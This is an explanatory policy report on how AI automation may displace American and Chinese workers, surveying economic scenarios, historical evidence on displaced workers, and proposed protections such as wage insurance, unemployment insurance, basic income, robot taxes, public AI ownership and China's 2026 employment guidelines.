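Automating some tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. A builder who gets plans, permits and bookkeeping for almost no money still needs an electrician to finish a house. SIEPR's *AI's on the job* (2026), an account of a Stanford economics conference, reports that the economist Chad Jones advised young workers to look for "weak links", the steps in a job that nobody can automate.

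*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, quantifies this idea. It assumes that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. Suppose spending is split evenly between automated and human tasks, and the automated ones become 75% cheaper while the human ones stay the same price. Under this assumption, the share of spending that goes to human tasks rises from a half to two-thirds.

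In their three scenarios for 2030, GDP is higher than it would have been without AI by 1.6% in the modest case, 8.3% in the middle case and 32% in the extreme case. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other jobs is 34% higher. Yet nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, because people can't easily switch occupations, for example from software engineer to electrician. Workers as a group also receive 45% of national income instead of 60%.

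Even the extreme scenario may understate the harm to displaced workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that someone who changes occupation immediately earns the usual wage in the new one. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could reduce the electrician's pay too, and they stop at 2030 largely for that reason.

Some customers may want a person even when a machine is cheaper, and where they refuse the machine, its price does not limit what workers can earn. Tawil expects therapists and judges to be safe for now, and describes optimists who think a richer society would spend more on work centred on people. But these preferences can be weaker than they seem. People still pay to hear live musicians, yet sound films put thousands of American cinema musicians out of work within a few years because audiences were content with a recording.

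A general collapse in wages would therefore require machines that could replace people in physical work and personal service as well as in office work. The Remote Labor Index does not cover physical work or personal service, so it provides no evidence on whether machines could do this. If AI spreads through office work first, the immediate difficulty will be moving bookkeepers and programmers into whatever work remains at close to their previous pay.

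### What happened to displaced workers in the past

A machine can cap wages long before it eliminates a job, as happened to cotton hand-weavers in Britain. Historians estimate that there were about 240,000 of them in both 1820 and 1830, but by 1830 their earnings had collapsed because they had to match the price of cloth from power looms. By 1850, only about 43,000 were left. The new mills hired mostly women and children to run the looms, so even the jobs that directly replaced hand-weaving often went to other people.

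Between the world wars, American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, who found that a decade later former operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or had stopped working. But young women who entered the job market after automation were as likely to have jobs as earlier generations had been, because offices and restaurants were hiring.

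The best-studied recent case of sudden displacement is the "China shock", which was caused by a surge of imports rather than by new technology. It eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, little more than 1% of total employment. The places it hit hardest generally regained all the employment they had lost, but Dynan and colleagues report that almost all of that recovery came from new people entering the local job market rather than from displaced workers finding jobs again. Counties with more exposure to Chinese imports also had larger increases in fatal drug overdoses.

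AI would probably displace people in particular occupations across the country, so it is less likely to ruin whole towns. That would protect local shops and tax revenues, but it wouldn't make a bookkeeper's skills more useful to a hospital that needs nurses.

Economists at Goldman Sachs followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s, to estimate how technological displacement affects pay. They identified the occupations that lost the most jobs to technology in each decade. Over the ten years after losing a job, the real earnings of workers displaced from those occupations grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*.

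Suppose three people each earn $60,000. After ten years, the one who stays employed throughout earns $72,000 in real terms, a rise of 20%. The one displaced by technology earns about $66,000, and the one displaced for another reason earns about $69,000. The Goldman economists attribute the extra loss mainly to people moving into more routine jobs, because technology had also made their old skills less valuable. People in declining occupations may differ from others in ways the economists could not measure, so technology may not explain the whole gap.

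Among workers displaced by technology, those who were younger, college-educated and urban lost about half as much as others, because they changed occupations more easily. AI is unusual in threatening many jobs that graduates do, so a degree may offer less protection this time.

### People displaced since 2025

Early figures for AI resemble those from earlier technologies. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Goldman's finding that people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Their return to full-time work was delayed by about five weeks if they were 35 or older and three weeks if they were younger. These workers had exposed jobs, but AI did not necessarily cause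 their layoffs. The figures also leave out graduates who never got a first job, the group for which the payroll studies find the most damage.

According to government data on all laid-off workers, 72.9% of people aged 25 to 54 who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in it had work in January 2026, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. About 49% of the long-serving workers who went from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. The decline is probably due more to weak hiring than to AI, but it means that workers displaced by AI are looking for jobs at a bad time.

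If AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, Goldman expects it to displace up to 9% of workers and slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%. In June its economist Joseph Briggs put the 9% at about 15 million people over a decade. A recession would make these losses worse. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically automated most during downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs stayed roughly stable in good years but dropped in each of several recessions and did not recover.

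If 15 million workers were displaced evenly over ten years, 125,000 would lose their jobs each month, equal to about 2% of the number US employers now hire monthly. If half of them lost their jobs in a single year of recession, the figure would be 625,000 a month, at a time when employers were hiring fewer people. Displaced workers might therefore find jobs if the losses were gradual, but not if the same number lost their jobs in a recession.

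### Four scenarios for the United States

Dynan and colleagues describe four scenarios for how AI could affect the US economy over the next 30 years. They compare each with Congressional Budget Office projections, which already include a small boost from AI. They don't estimate how likely each scenario is.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Reduction in people working | Extra GDP after 30 years | Who receives the extra income |
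|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incomes rise | 0.5 points | None | 16% | Everyone, in proportion to existing income |
| Inequality increases | 0.5 points | None | 16% | Workers and owners of capital in the top fifth |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | 16% | Workers and owners of capital in the top fifth |
| Capital wins and job losses are permanent | 1 point | 6% | 35% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

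In the third scenario, new jobs emerge, but many displaced workers can't find one that suits their skills. Within a decade, unemployment is one percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been, and the share of adults working or looking for work is one point lower. About 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time. Since different people would lose their jobs each year, many millions would be put out of work over the decades. The shock is bigger than the one from Chinese imports, even though the economy is richer.

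In the fourth scenario, unemployment gradually rises by two percentage points and the share of adults in the labour force falls by four. By the same rough estimate, AI keeps about 10 million people out of work. People who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI. The economy grows faster than in the other scenarios, but federal debt falls no more than in the second, because the United States taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. More people also need the government's help.

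Dynan and colleagues also mention better outcomes that they did not model. AI might help less-educated workers most and reduce inequality, or higher pay might lead people to choose shorter hours. In the third and fourth scenarios, jobs disappear at a moderate pace, which allows some older workers to retire and young people to train for other fields. If the same number of jobs disappeared within a few years, many more workers would be laid off.

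Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette in *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs* that significant job losses were very likely over the next couple of decades. He expected most of the people who lost their jobs, but not all, to find new work. He also said that AI's effects so far are of very little use for predicting its effects in five or ten years.

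### What economists expect

Half of the 16 economists in the June survey, published in the Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026), expected no net change in the number of jobs. That forecast would hold even if AI eliminated ten million jobs, as long as it created ten million others. The survey doesn't show whether the new jobs would go to the people who lost the old ones or pay them as much.

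Economists seem to disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) drew this conclusion from how much each kind of disagreement contributed to the spread of experts' forecasts. Better benchmark scores alone are therefore unlikely to settle the argument. Two economists could agree that agents will complete nearly every freelance project by 2028 and still disagree about whether the freelancers would find other work.

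### Ordinary automation first, deeper displacement later

Optimists and pessimists could both be right, at different times. Leicht expects AI to resemble earlier automation at first, with agents taking over some tasks, people moving to others, and lower prices creating new demand. Deeper displacement would begin once agents could do whole jobs without people and were good at so many kinds of work that displaced workers had few other jobs to move to. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) similarly describes several waves, each requiring different policies.

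Leicht guesses that about five years would separate the two phases, because some skills are hard to train into AI and because political opposition would slow its spread. The gap could be shorter, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from about 4% to 41% between March and November 2026. But the index covers only digital projects, and firms take time to reorganise.

If Leicht is right about the order, several years of healthy employment would not show that the danger had passed. People who had warned of deep displacement would look wrong just before it began, and politicians might stop listening to them. An early sign of the later phase would be people losing a second occupation to AI soon after moving into it. Workers displaced by earlier technologies also became unemployed again more often than other displaced workers, so only a rate of repeat job loss well above theirs would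 suggest that the later phase had begun.

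## What the proposed protections for workers would do

Some proposals to protect workers from AI would keep people in their jobs longer, and others would pay or train people after they lose their jobs. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, sorts these proposals into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts.

Suppose a bank plans to replace most of its 1,000 call-centre workers with AI. A brake would slow the replacement, for example through a law requiring people to handle complaints. A steer would change what the bank or its workers choose to do, perhaps through a tax break for keeping staff or a grant for anyone who trains as a nurse. A buffer, such as unemployment insurance, would reduce the harm to people who lost their jobs. A shift would change how the country shares work or income, for example through a shorter working week or a public fund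 that owned part of the AI companies.

### Brakes and steers

Most measures to slow automation reserve a task for people, as Illinois does for mental health treatment. Such a law costs the government very little, but customers pay higher prices. Suppose an hour with a counsellor costs $150 and an hour with a machine would cost $5. The law protects the counsellor's income and may protect patients from bad advice, but some people who can't afford $150 will get no help.

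Nobody has yet measured how these laws affect employment. The closest evidence comes from occupational licensing, which also reserves work for certain people. About 24% of US workers hold a licence or certificate. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) cites research finding that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without matching benefits. The comparison is loose because licensing keeps out other workers, not machines.

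Another way to slow layoffs is to pay employers to keep people. Under Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme, a firm short of work cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some workers, and the government makes up part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers credits the scheme with helping Germany become the only G7 country where unemployment didn't rise during the 2008 financial crisis. But German manufacturers expected their orders to come back. If software has permanently taken over a bookkeeper's work, paying her employer to keep her only postpones the layoff.

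Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by proposing tax credits only for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. It concedes that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. They would also reward companies that were going to retrain their staff anyway.

The main proposal for steering employers is to tax labour and software equally, which would remove an existing incentive to automate. Governments can also steer workers towards particular jobs. Brookings wants public and private money to bring millions of people into skilled nursing and the building trades, which already have too few workers. Filling existing shortages is safer than guessing which jobs AI will eliminate, but Brookings doesn't call these careers "future-proof", and training an electrician takes years.

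### Retraining

Retraining makes sense if employers have vacancies that displaced workers could fill with new skills. General public programmes in the United States usually give people advice and a voucher for a course. In the largest recent test, the research company Mathematica randomly assigned tens of thousands of jobseekers in 28 areas to different levels of help. Personal help from staff, including career counselling and job-search advice, raised earnings modestly. Adding money for training did not clearly raise earnings further over the next 30 months.

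Thirty months may be too short, since people in training give up earnings while they study. The economist Benjamin Hyman tracked workers for ten years after they lost their jobs to imports. These workers could apply for trade adjustment assistance, which paid for retraining and longer benefits. Some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers whose investigators were lenient or strict. Workers who got the assistance earned about $50,000 more in total over the decade, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of it. The assistance included more than training, so training may not explain the whole gain.

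Programmes tied to employers in one sector have done better. The organisers find out which jobs local employers can't fill, select applicants who are likely to succeed, train them for a particular certificate and help them get hired. Lawrence Katz and his colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found that participants earned 14% to 39% more than the comparison group in the year after training. The cost per person was roughly $5,000 to $7,000 in one trial and about $28,000 at Year Up, which gives young adults months of classes followed by an internship.

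These results may not carry over to people displaced by AI. Year Up trains people for work in information technology and finance, and one of the most successful programmes in the trials, Per Scholas, teaches computer support. AI can now do much of that work. The organisers also turned away many applicants, so a programme that had to accept every laid-off clerk would probably achieve less.

Training can also help one person while harming another. In a French experiment across 235 public employment offices, Bruno Crépon and his colleagues varied the share of young jobseekers who got intensive help. Those who got it found stable jobs sooner, but partly by taking jobs that other jobseekers in the same area would have got, especially where work was scarce. An ordinary trial would not have measured this loss and would have overstated the benefit.

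According to Brookings, the United States spends little on training for its size and gets a poor return. Most of its subsidies go to young people at college. A larger budget for general courses would probably do little good, but sectoral programmes look worth expanding if employers help choose the courses and have jobs to offer at the end.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a worse-paid job after a layoff. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) gives the example of a 52-year-old assembly worker in Tennessee who loses her job to foreign competition and finds a lower-paid one in a shop. The payments cover half the difference in her pay for about two years.

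She could have received this under the US trade adjustment programme, which offered wage insurance only to people aged 50 or over. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used the age limit to measure the insurance's effect, because someone laid off at 49 years and 11 months is much like someone laid off at 50, except that only the second can claim. *Wage insurance* (2024), a summary of their study, calls the policy promising in ways that ordinary unemployment benefits are not. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the next few years. AI Frontiers says eligibility raised their probability of employment by 8% to 17%, and that the programme largely paid for itself because the government collected more tax and paid less in other benefits.

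Other countries have had less success. In a randomised Canadian trial in the 1990s, researchers offered displaced workers three-quarters of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job quickly. The offer had little effect on whether they worked. Anthropic also calls the German evidence discouraging. The American result comes from people around 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, so it may not hold for a 28-year-old programmer.

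Robert Litan, an economist who has promoted wage insurance for two decades, applies the idea to AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026). The plan gives new details and costs for what he now calls transition insurance. He proposed an earlier version with Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren in Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*. That version would have covered half of a permanently displaced worker's lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year for two years. They estimated that it would cost $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker.

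Under those earlier terms, a bookkeeper whose pay fell from $60,000 a year to $44,000 would receive $8,000 a year, bringing her income to $52,000. A financial analyst whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would receive only the $10,000 maximum, a fifth of what he had lost. Because AI threatens many well-paid jobs, a low cap would leave a large part of the losses uncovered, but raising it would mean spending public money on people who still earn more than most taxpayers.

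The cost would rise with the number of displaced workers. Goldman Sachs's estimate of about 15 million over a decade averages 1.5 million a year. If each of them lost as much as the bookkeeper and claimed for the full two years, the payments would come to $24 billion a year before any savings on other benefits.

Litan, Brainard and Warren's plan covered full-time workers displaced for any reason. That is a big advantage over a scheme only for workers displaced by AI, since researchers with millions of payroll records still can't agree on which jobs AI has eliminated. The trade programme made groups of workers show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. Equitable Growth (2026), the website of a Washington research group, concludes from this that future programmes should avoid complex approvals, which delay aid when people most need it.

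Wage insurance replaces only pay. A worker who moves from a good job to a bad one often also loses sick leave and a predictable income, as Mint's *A universal basic income won’t solve the AI unemployment problem* points out. The scheme rewards people for taking available jobs and gives nothing to those who find none, so it would help least if AI left too few jobs.

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of people's wages while they look for work. In most US states it lasts up to six months.

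Only about one in four unemployed Americans receive unemployment insurance, and fewer than 13% do in some states, according to Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work*. The self-employed, most contractors and many part-time workers don't qualify. Graduates who have never had a job don't qualify either, though the evidence of AI displacement is strongest for their age group. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims have not increased with unemployment in 2026, so a government that watched claims for signs of AI displacement could miss it.

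The same research group's November 2026 plan, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, argues for helping workers now, even though the pace and scale of AI job loss are uncertain. The group's other work on the subject proposes supporting new and returning jobseekers as well as people who have been laid off. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, calls for a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility, and payments that are automatically extended when layoffs rise.

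The United States has about 7 million unemployed people. If a quarter of them receive benefits, raising the share to half would add roughly 1.75 million recipients. Paying each of them $500 a week would cost about $45 billion a year. The cost would be much higher in a recession, but so would the benefit to shops and landlords, because unemployed people spend most of what they receive.

Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, warn that larger safety nets could "idle millions of workers". Benefits do give people a reason to look for work less urgently. But Anthropic cites studies finding that longer unemployment benefits in the last two US recessions helped families pay for essentials and did little to discourage people from looking for work. Jobs were scarce for much of that time, so permanently longer benefits in a normal economy might discourage people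 more.

Six months may be too short for someone who has to learn a new occupation. Edwards (2026) proposes letting people choose public employment instead of benefits, for example in an enlarged AmeriCorps, the national service programme. She considers health insurance the biggest obstacle to a long-term programme. Americans who lose their jobs can usually keep their employer's plan for a while if they pay the employer's share as well as their own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, or about $2,250 a month, according to KFF, a health research organisation. A benefit of $500 a week would not cover that. For many families, affordable health cover would therefore be worth more than a somewhat larger benefit.

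### Cash for everyone

A universal basic income would give every adult a regular payment with no conditions. People could use it to retrain, care for relatives or turn down bad jobs, and officials would not have to decide who deserved it. It would also reach the graduates and contractors whom unemployment insurance does not cover.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, organised the largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The first results, published in 2024, showed that recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, but the payments left them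 nearly $10,000 a year ahead. They spent more on food, rent and helping relatives, but did not find noticeably better jobs.

Finland ran a trial that was closer to the situation of displaced workers. In 2017 and 2018 it paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept even if they found work. In the first year they worked and earned about as much as other unemployed people. In the second year they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group, but the government had tightened the rules for ordinary benefits that year, so the difference is hard to interpret. People did not give up work in large numbers in either country.

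A basic income of $1,000 a month for about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than two-fifths of current federal spending. The government could recover part of that from well-off people, but only through very large tax rises. Yet $12,000 a year would replace only a fifth of the pay from a lost $60,000 job. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* objects that equal payments would use up the money "regardless of need", and proposes job creation and targeted support instead. A column in Mint calls basic income "deeply conservative and profoundly inadequate" because it would leave bad jobs as they are.

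### Why a trial can't predict the effect of a national income

A national payment could change wages, rents and taxes, but trials with a few thousand recipients are too small to have these effects. Landlords might raise rents if their tenants had more money and builders could not add homes. Employers might have to pay more for unpleasant work. The trials also used outside money, so nobody in them paid the higher taxes that a national scheme would require. Some people might also make bigger changes to their lives for a permanent income than for one that ended after three years.

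The effect of a basic income on employment depends even more on whether jobs are scarce. Suppose a town has 100 workers and 105 jobs. If a basic income leads five people to stop working, employment falls by five. But if AI has left the town with only 80 jobs, five unemployed people can replace the five who stop working, and employment stays at 80. A trial would record five people leaving work in both cases. The OpenResearch payments began during the pandemic and continued through 2022, when American employers had record numbers of vacancies, so most of the results come from conditions like those in the first case.

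Marinescu writes in *Resilient by Design* that the worry about discouraging work matters less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy. The best evidence on payments to a whole population comes from Alaska, which has sent nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend increased part-time work but did not reduce overall employment, perhaps because people spent the money locally and created jobs. But the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and Alaskans don't pay for it through taxes on their wages. Neither Alaska nor the trials can show whether people would live well on a payment that was their only income.

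### Sharing out the work

If ten people each work 40 hours a week and AI reduces the total work to 320 hours, their employer can dismiss two of them or cut everyone to 32 hours. A four-day week would spread the loss across all ten workers. Brookings counts it as a shift and notes that several countries have tried it for over a decade, with almost no connection to the debate about AI.

In a British pilot in 2022, 56 of 61 companies continued the shorter week after six months, usually with no loss of pay or revenue. But the companies had volunteered, the pilot had no comparison group, and they were trying to do the same work in fewer hours. If AI did the work of the lost hours, the employer would have to cut pay or accept lower profits, and a rival that dismissed staff instead of shortening their week would have lower costs.

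Governments can also create work. Anthropic suggests spending part of any surplus from AI on jobs in care, teaching and other fields where people are hard to replace and already in short supply. South Korea's jobs programme for older people employed about 840,000 of them in 2021, according to AI Frontiers. These jobs would give people something useful to do as well as an income. But five million of them, at $50,000 each in wages and other costs, would cost $250 billion a year.

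### A tax base that depends on wages

Personal income and payroll taxes raise more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from people's pay. If AI moves income from workers to owners, the government could collect less just as more people need help.

How much tax revenue a government loses as income shifts from workers to owners depends on how fast the economy grows. Suppose a country has a national income of $100, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners, and taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. It collects $24. If the workers' share drops to $45, as in the most extreme scenario of Korinek and his colleagues, it collects $21.75. National income would have to grow by about 10% to make up the difference. In that scenario, national income is almost a third higher than it would be without AI, so total revenue would rise even though it fell as a share of income.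 The government would still have to raise tax rates if it wanted its budget to grow with the economy.

Growth from AI may leave less money for new programmes than it seems to. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised everyone's income without eliminating jobs, federal debt in 30 years would be 39 percentage points of GDP lower than currently projected. But 30 of those points come from public spending growing more slowly than national income. Retired people's benefits, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. If Congress kept spending in line with income, as it has generally done outside the largest benefit programmes, much of the improvement would disappear.

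Anthropic lists possible new sources of revenue without choosing between them. They include higher taxes on capital gains, a tax on consumption, and levies on AI use, measured in tokens, computing power or revenue. A consumption tax would raise money whether people's income came from wages or profits, but it would take a larger share of poorer people's income because they spend more of it. A token tax would be easy to collect from a few large companies, but it would tax a hospital that used AI to help its nurses as heavily as one that used AI to replace them. Casar, one of the sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence, would tax companies that stand to make billions from layoffs. To tax layoffs directly, officials would have to determine why each worker had lost a job, and employers could easily disguise the reason.

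### What economic models say about a robot tax

Almost ten years ago, Bill Gates suggested a "robot tax" to slow automation and pay for retraining. Economists usually advise against taxing machines that businesses use for production, because the tax makes the economy as a whole poorer. They would rather let firms use the best machines and then redistribute the income. This works only if the government can find the people who lost out and compensate them. If it can't, taxing the machines may be the next best option, because it raises demand for the workers they would replace.

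In economists' models, the best tax on robots is modest. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated the best rate for industrial robots at between 1% and 3.7%. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded that a government should tax robots while older workers who can't change occupation are still working, and stop once they have retired. By then, young people will have chosen other careers, and the tax would only make the economy less productive.

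A low tax on automation would block only the least useful automation. If software costs $98 and replaces clerks who cost $100, a 3% tax raises its price to almost $101 and the firm keeps the clerks. If the software costs $20, the firm still replaces them. This is sensible, because the $98 software saves the economy almost nothing, but it also means that such a low tax would not protect many people from very good AI. The models also assume that officials can tell robots from other equipment. This is much harder with software, since the same program may replace one worker and help another.

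### Public ownership of AI

A government could own part of the AI companies instead of taxing their profits each year. Alaska and Norway already invest oil money in funds that belong to the public. Garekar reports that Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock to create a similar fund. The fund would have much to share with the public only if AI companies became extremely profitable.

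Suppose a public fund held half the shares of AI companies worth $6 trillion, a stake of $3 trillion. If it paid out 4% a year, it could spend $120 billion annually, enough to give 270 million adults about $440 each or five million displaced workers $24,000 each. To pay every adult $1,000 a month, the fund would need about $81 trillion, roughly two and a half times what the US economy produces in a year. A public stake in today's AI companies could therefore provide a good buffer against job loss, but it could not replace most people's wages unless the companies grew enormously.

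If competition drives down the price of AI, most of the gains will go to the businesses that use it and to their customers rather than to AI companies. A public fund that owned shares across the whole stock market would therefore be a better hedge than one that owned only AI companies. Public ownership would also give the government a financial reason to be lenient with companies it has to regulate.

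A different plan would give people their own shares. Anthropic wants an investment account for every American, starting with children, young adults and workers in exposed occupations. Account holders could use the money for retraining or moving house, and AI companies could contribute stock. AI Frontiers reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want to begin experimenting now with this idea, known as "universal basic capital", because wide ownership would take decades to build up. If an account earns 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 in five years and $4,320 in thirty. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon.

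### What AI companies propose, and why

Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends wage insurance, training and the investment accounts. At about 10%, it recommends expanding unemployment insurance and paying people whose benefits have run out. At that level it would also support rules that slow displacement, provided they apply to every company. For unemployment above the worst rates in history, it lists basic income, a public wealth fund and new taxes as options, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

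According to Brookings, an OpenAI paper described a public wealth fund but endorsed no specific proposal. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Altman had met Sanders to discuss a public stake in companies such as OpenAI. That week, President Trump said he would talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public, though he did not say how.

AI companies have reasons to promote these ideas. The promise of a dividend may make voters more willing to accept job losses, and a fund that depends on AI profits gives the public a reason to want those profits. Supporting a tax that Congress may never pass also costs a company nothing. The Sling, an economics site critical of large companies, says AI companies probably fund many of the policy groups that promote universal basic capital.

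Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check what it would pay, and when. It says it is willing to pay its "fair share", but its framework is much more specific about the help workers should get than about who should pay for it. Taxpayers would fund most of the programmes until unemployment is far above its present 4%. But Anthropic also supports rules that slow displacement. This goes against its interest in selling more AI, at least if it still supports those rules when unemployment reaches 10%.

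Voluntary funding to help workers is small so far. Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* describes Raise Us, a $500 million fund that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched in 2026 to help workers change jobs. Its first partners include Anthropic and Bank of America. Divided among the 15 million workers in Goldman's estimate of displacement, the fund would come to about $33 each. It could do more good by testing which kinds of training work and leaving the government to pay for them on a large scale. Raimondo opposes both a slowdown in AI and a universal basic income.

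### Which protections depend on how many jobs AI displaces

Recessions and factory closures will keep putting people out of work even if AI displaces hardly anyone, so better unemployment insurance, affordable health cover between jobs, faster payment systems and training tied to real vacancies would still be useful. These measures cost little when few people need them. Wage insurance probably belongs in the same group, though the Canadian trial is a good reason to test it on younger workers before offering it to everyone.

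A national basic income, millions of public jobs and heavy new taxes on AI make sense as a response to AI only if it displaces many workers for a long time. If most people could still find decent jobs, smaller programmes could handle the problem and cost taxpayers much less money. Some people want these measures for reasons unrelated to AI, such as reducing poverty. A robot tax is useful only when displacement is fast and most of the people affected can't change occupation.

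Public ownership, through a fund or investment accounts, is most valuable if a large share of the economy's income goes to the owners of AI, but a government that waits until then will have to pay much more for the shares. If AI displaces few workers, the public still owns ordinary investments, which may do well or badly. So a modest, diversified fund is easier to justify now than a large stake in a few AI companies.

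Some measures that help when displacement is mild could do harm if it is severe. Marinescu would insure people's earnings and encourage them back to work if unemployment were brief, but guarantee them an income if it were widespread and lasting. Anthropic warns that wage insurance and retention credits, which go only to people with jobs, could strengthen the link between income and employment just when a country needed to loosen it. It expects to phase out some of these measures if unemployment rises above any level on record.

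## What governments have done about AI job loss

Hardly any government has passed a law specifically to protect workers from AI. China has issued national guidelines, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills that are mostly about collecting data. The rules that already bind employers are largely general labour laws, which apply to layoffs whatever the reason.

### China's guidelines

The General Office of China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued 18 guidelines on AI and employment dated 16 October 2026 and published them a week later. News reports disagree about whether the guidelines impose duties on employers. NDTV Profit says in its summary that companies "must" assess AI job losses and notify affected workers, and *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, also describes a requirement. But Rai (2026) writes in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect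 workers from AI job losses?* that the government encourages advance notice. Infobae's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026) reports no general obligations or deadlines for companies.

The official text supports the weaker reading. The General Office addressed it to provincial governments and ministries, not to companies. The text encourages companies to "explore" an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them move to other jobs. It sets no minimum length for the period and no penalty for skipping it. A company that gave its clerks a week's warning would not break the guidelines, though it might break labour laws.

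Officials have firmer instructions. When they review an AI project in a field that businesses need government permission to enter, they should also assess the risk to employment if the project could cause large job losses. In other fields they should assess projects "in light of actual conditions", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

Suppose a city reviews a plan for driverless taxis and finds that 5,000 drivers would lose their jobs. Under the guidelines, its departments should coordinate help for the drivers, but the city could still approve the taxis. The review could get help to the drivers sooner, but it would save their jobs only if officials delayed or shrank the project.

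Under the guidelines, officials should also be cautious about how widely and quickly AI spreads in labour-intensive industries, and promote it first in dangerous jobs and those short of workers. The guidelines don't name specific industries or limit how fast AI can spread, so they give officials little help in choosing between a more productive factory and its workers' jobs. Local officials are also under pressure to spread AI quickly under the government's separate "AI Plus" campaign. By the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

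The government can do much of the rest itself. Officials should offer displaced workers career advice, training and job referrals, and pay unemployment insurance in full and on time to those who qualify. They should share employment data between departments, survey AI's effects on jobs, and add AI to existing plans for dealing with mass unemployment.

The Chinese government is acting mostly on a forecast of AI's effect on jobs. Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called that effect highly uncertain but said policymakers should prepare before people feel it, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. Zhang Dandan of Peking University sees a shift away from letting technology advance first and leaving the labour market to adapt. She told China Daily, in comments relayed by the Egyptian news site El Balad, that businesses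 take time to adopt new AI, which gives policymakers a chance to prepare.

Even so, preparation has been slow. According to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, the State Council called for stronger assessment of AI's employment risks in August 2025, and the labour ministry promised a dedicated policy document in January 2026. The guidelines came 14 months after the State Council's call. Stricter measures may follow. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit told Lianhe Zaobao, in *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*, that he would not rule out future government guidance on layoffs.

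There is no evidence yet that the guidelines have kept anyone in work. In September, the month before they appeared, the urban unemployment rate was 5.2% overall and 18% among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students. A later fall in these rates would not show that the guidelines had worked, because the economy and the number of new graduates also affect these rates.

### Chinese law on dismissals

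China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, gives workers stronger protection. It allows an employer to dismiss someone if a "material change" in circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on a new one. Geopolitechs describes arbitration cases in Beijing in which employers tried to use this rule after giving a person's work to AI. The arbitrators decided that replacing a role with AI was not a material change.

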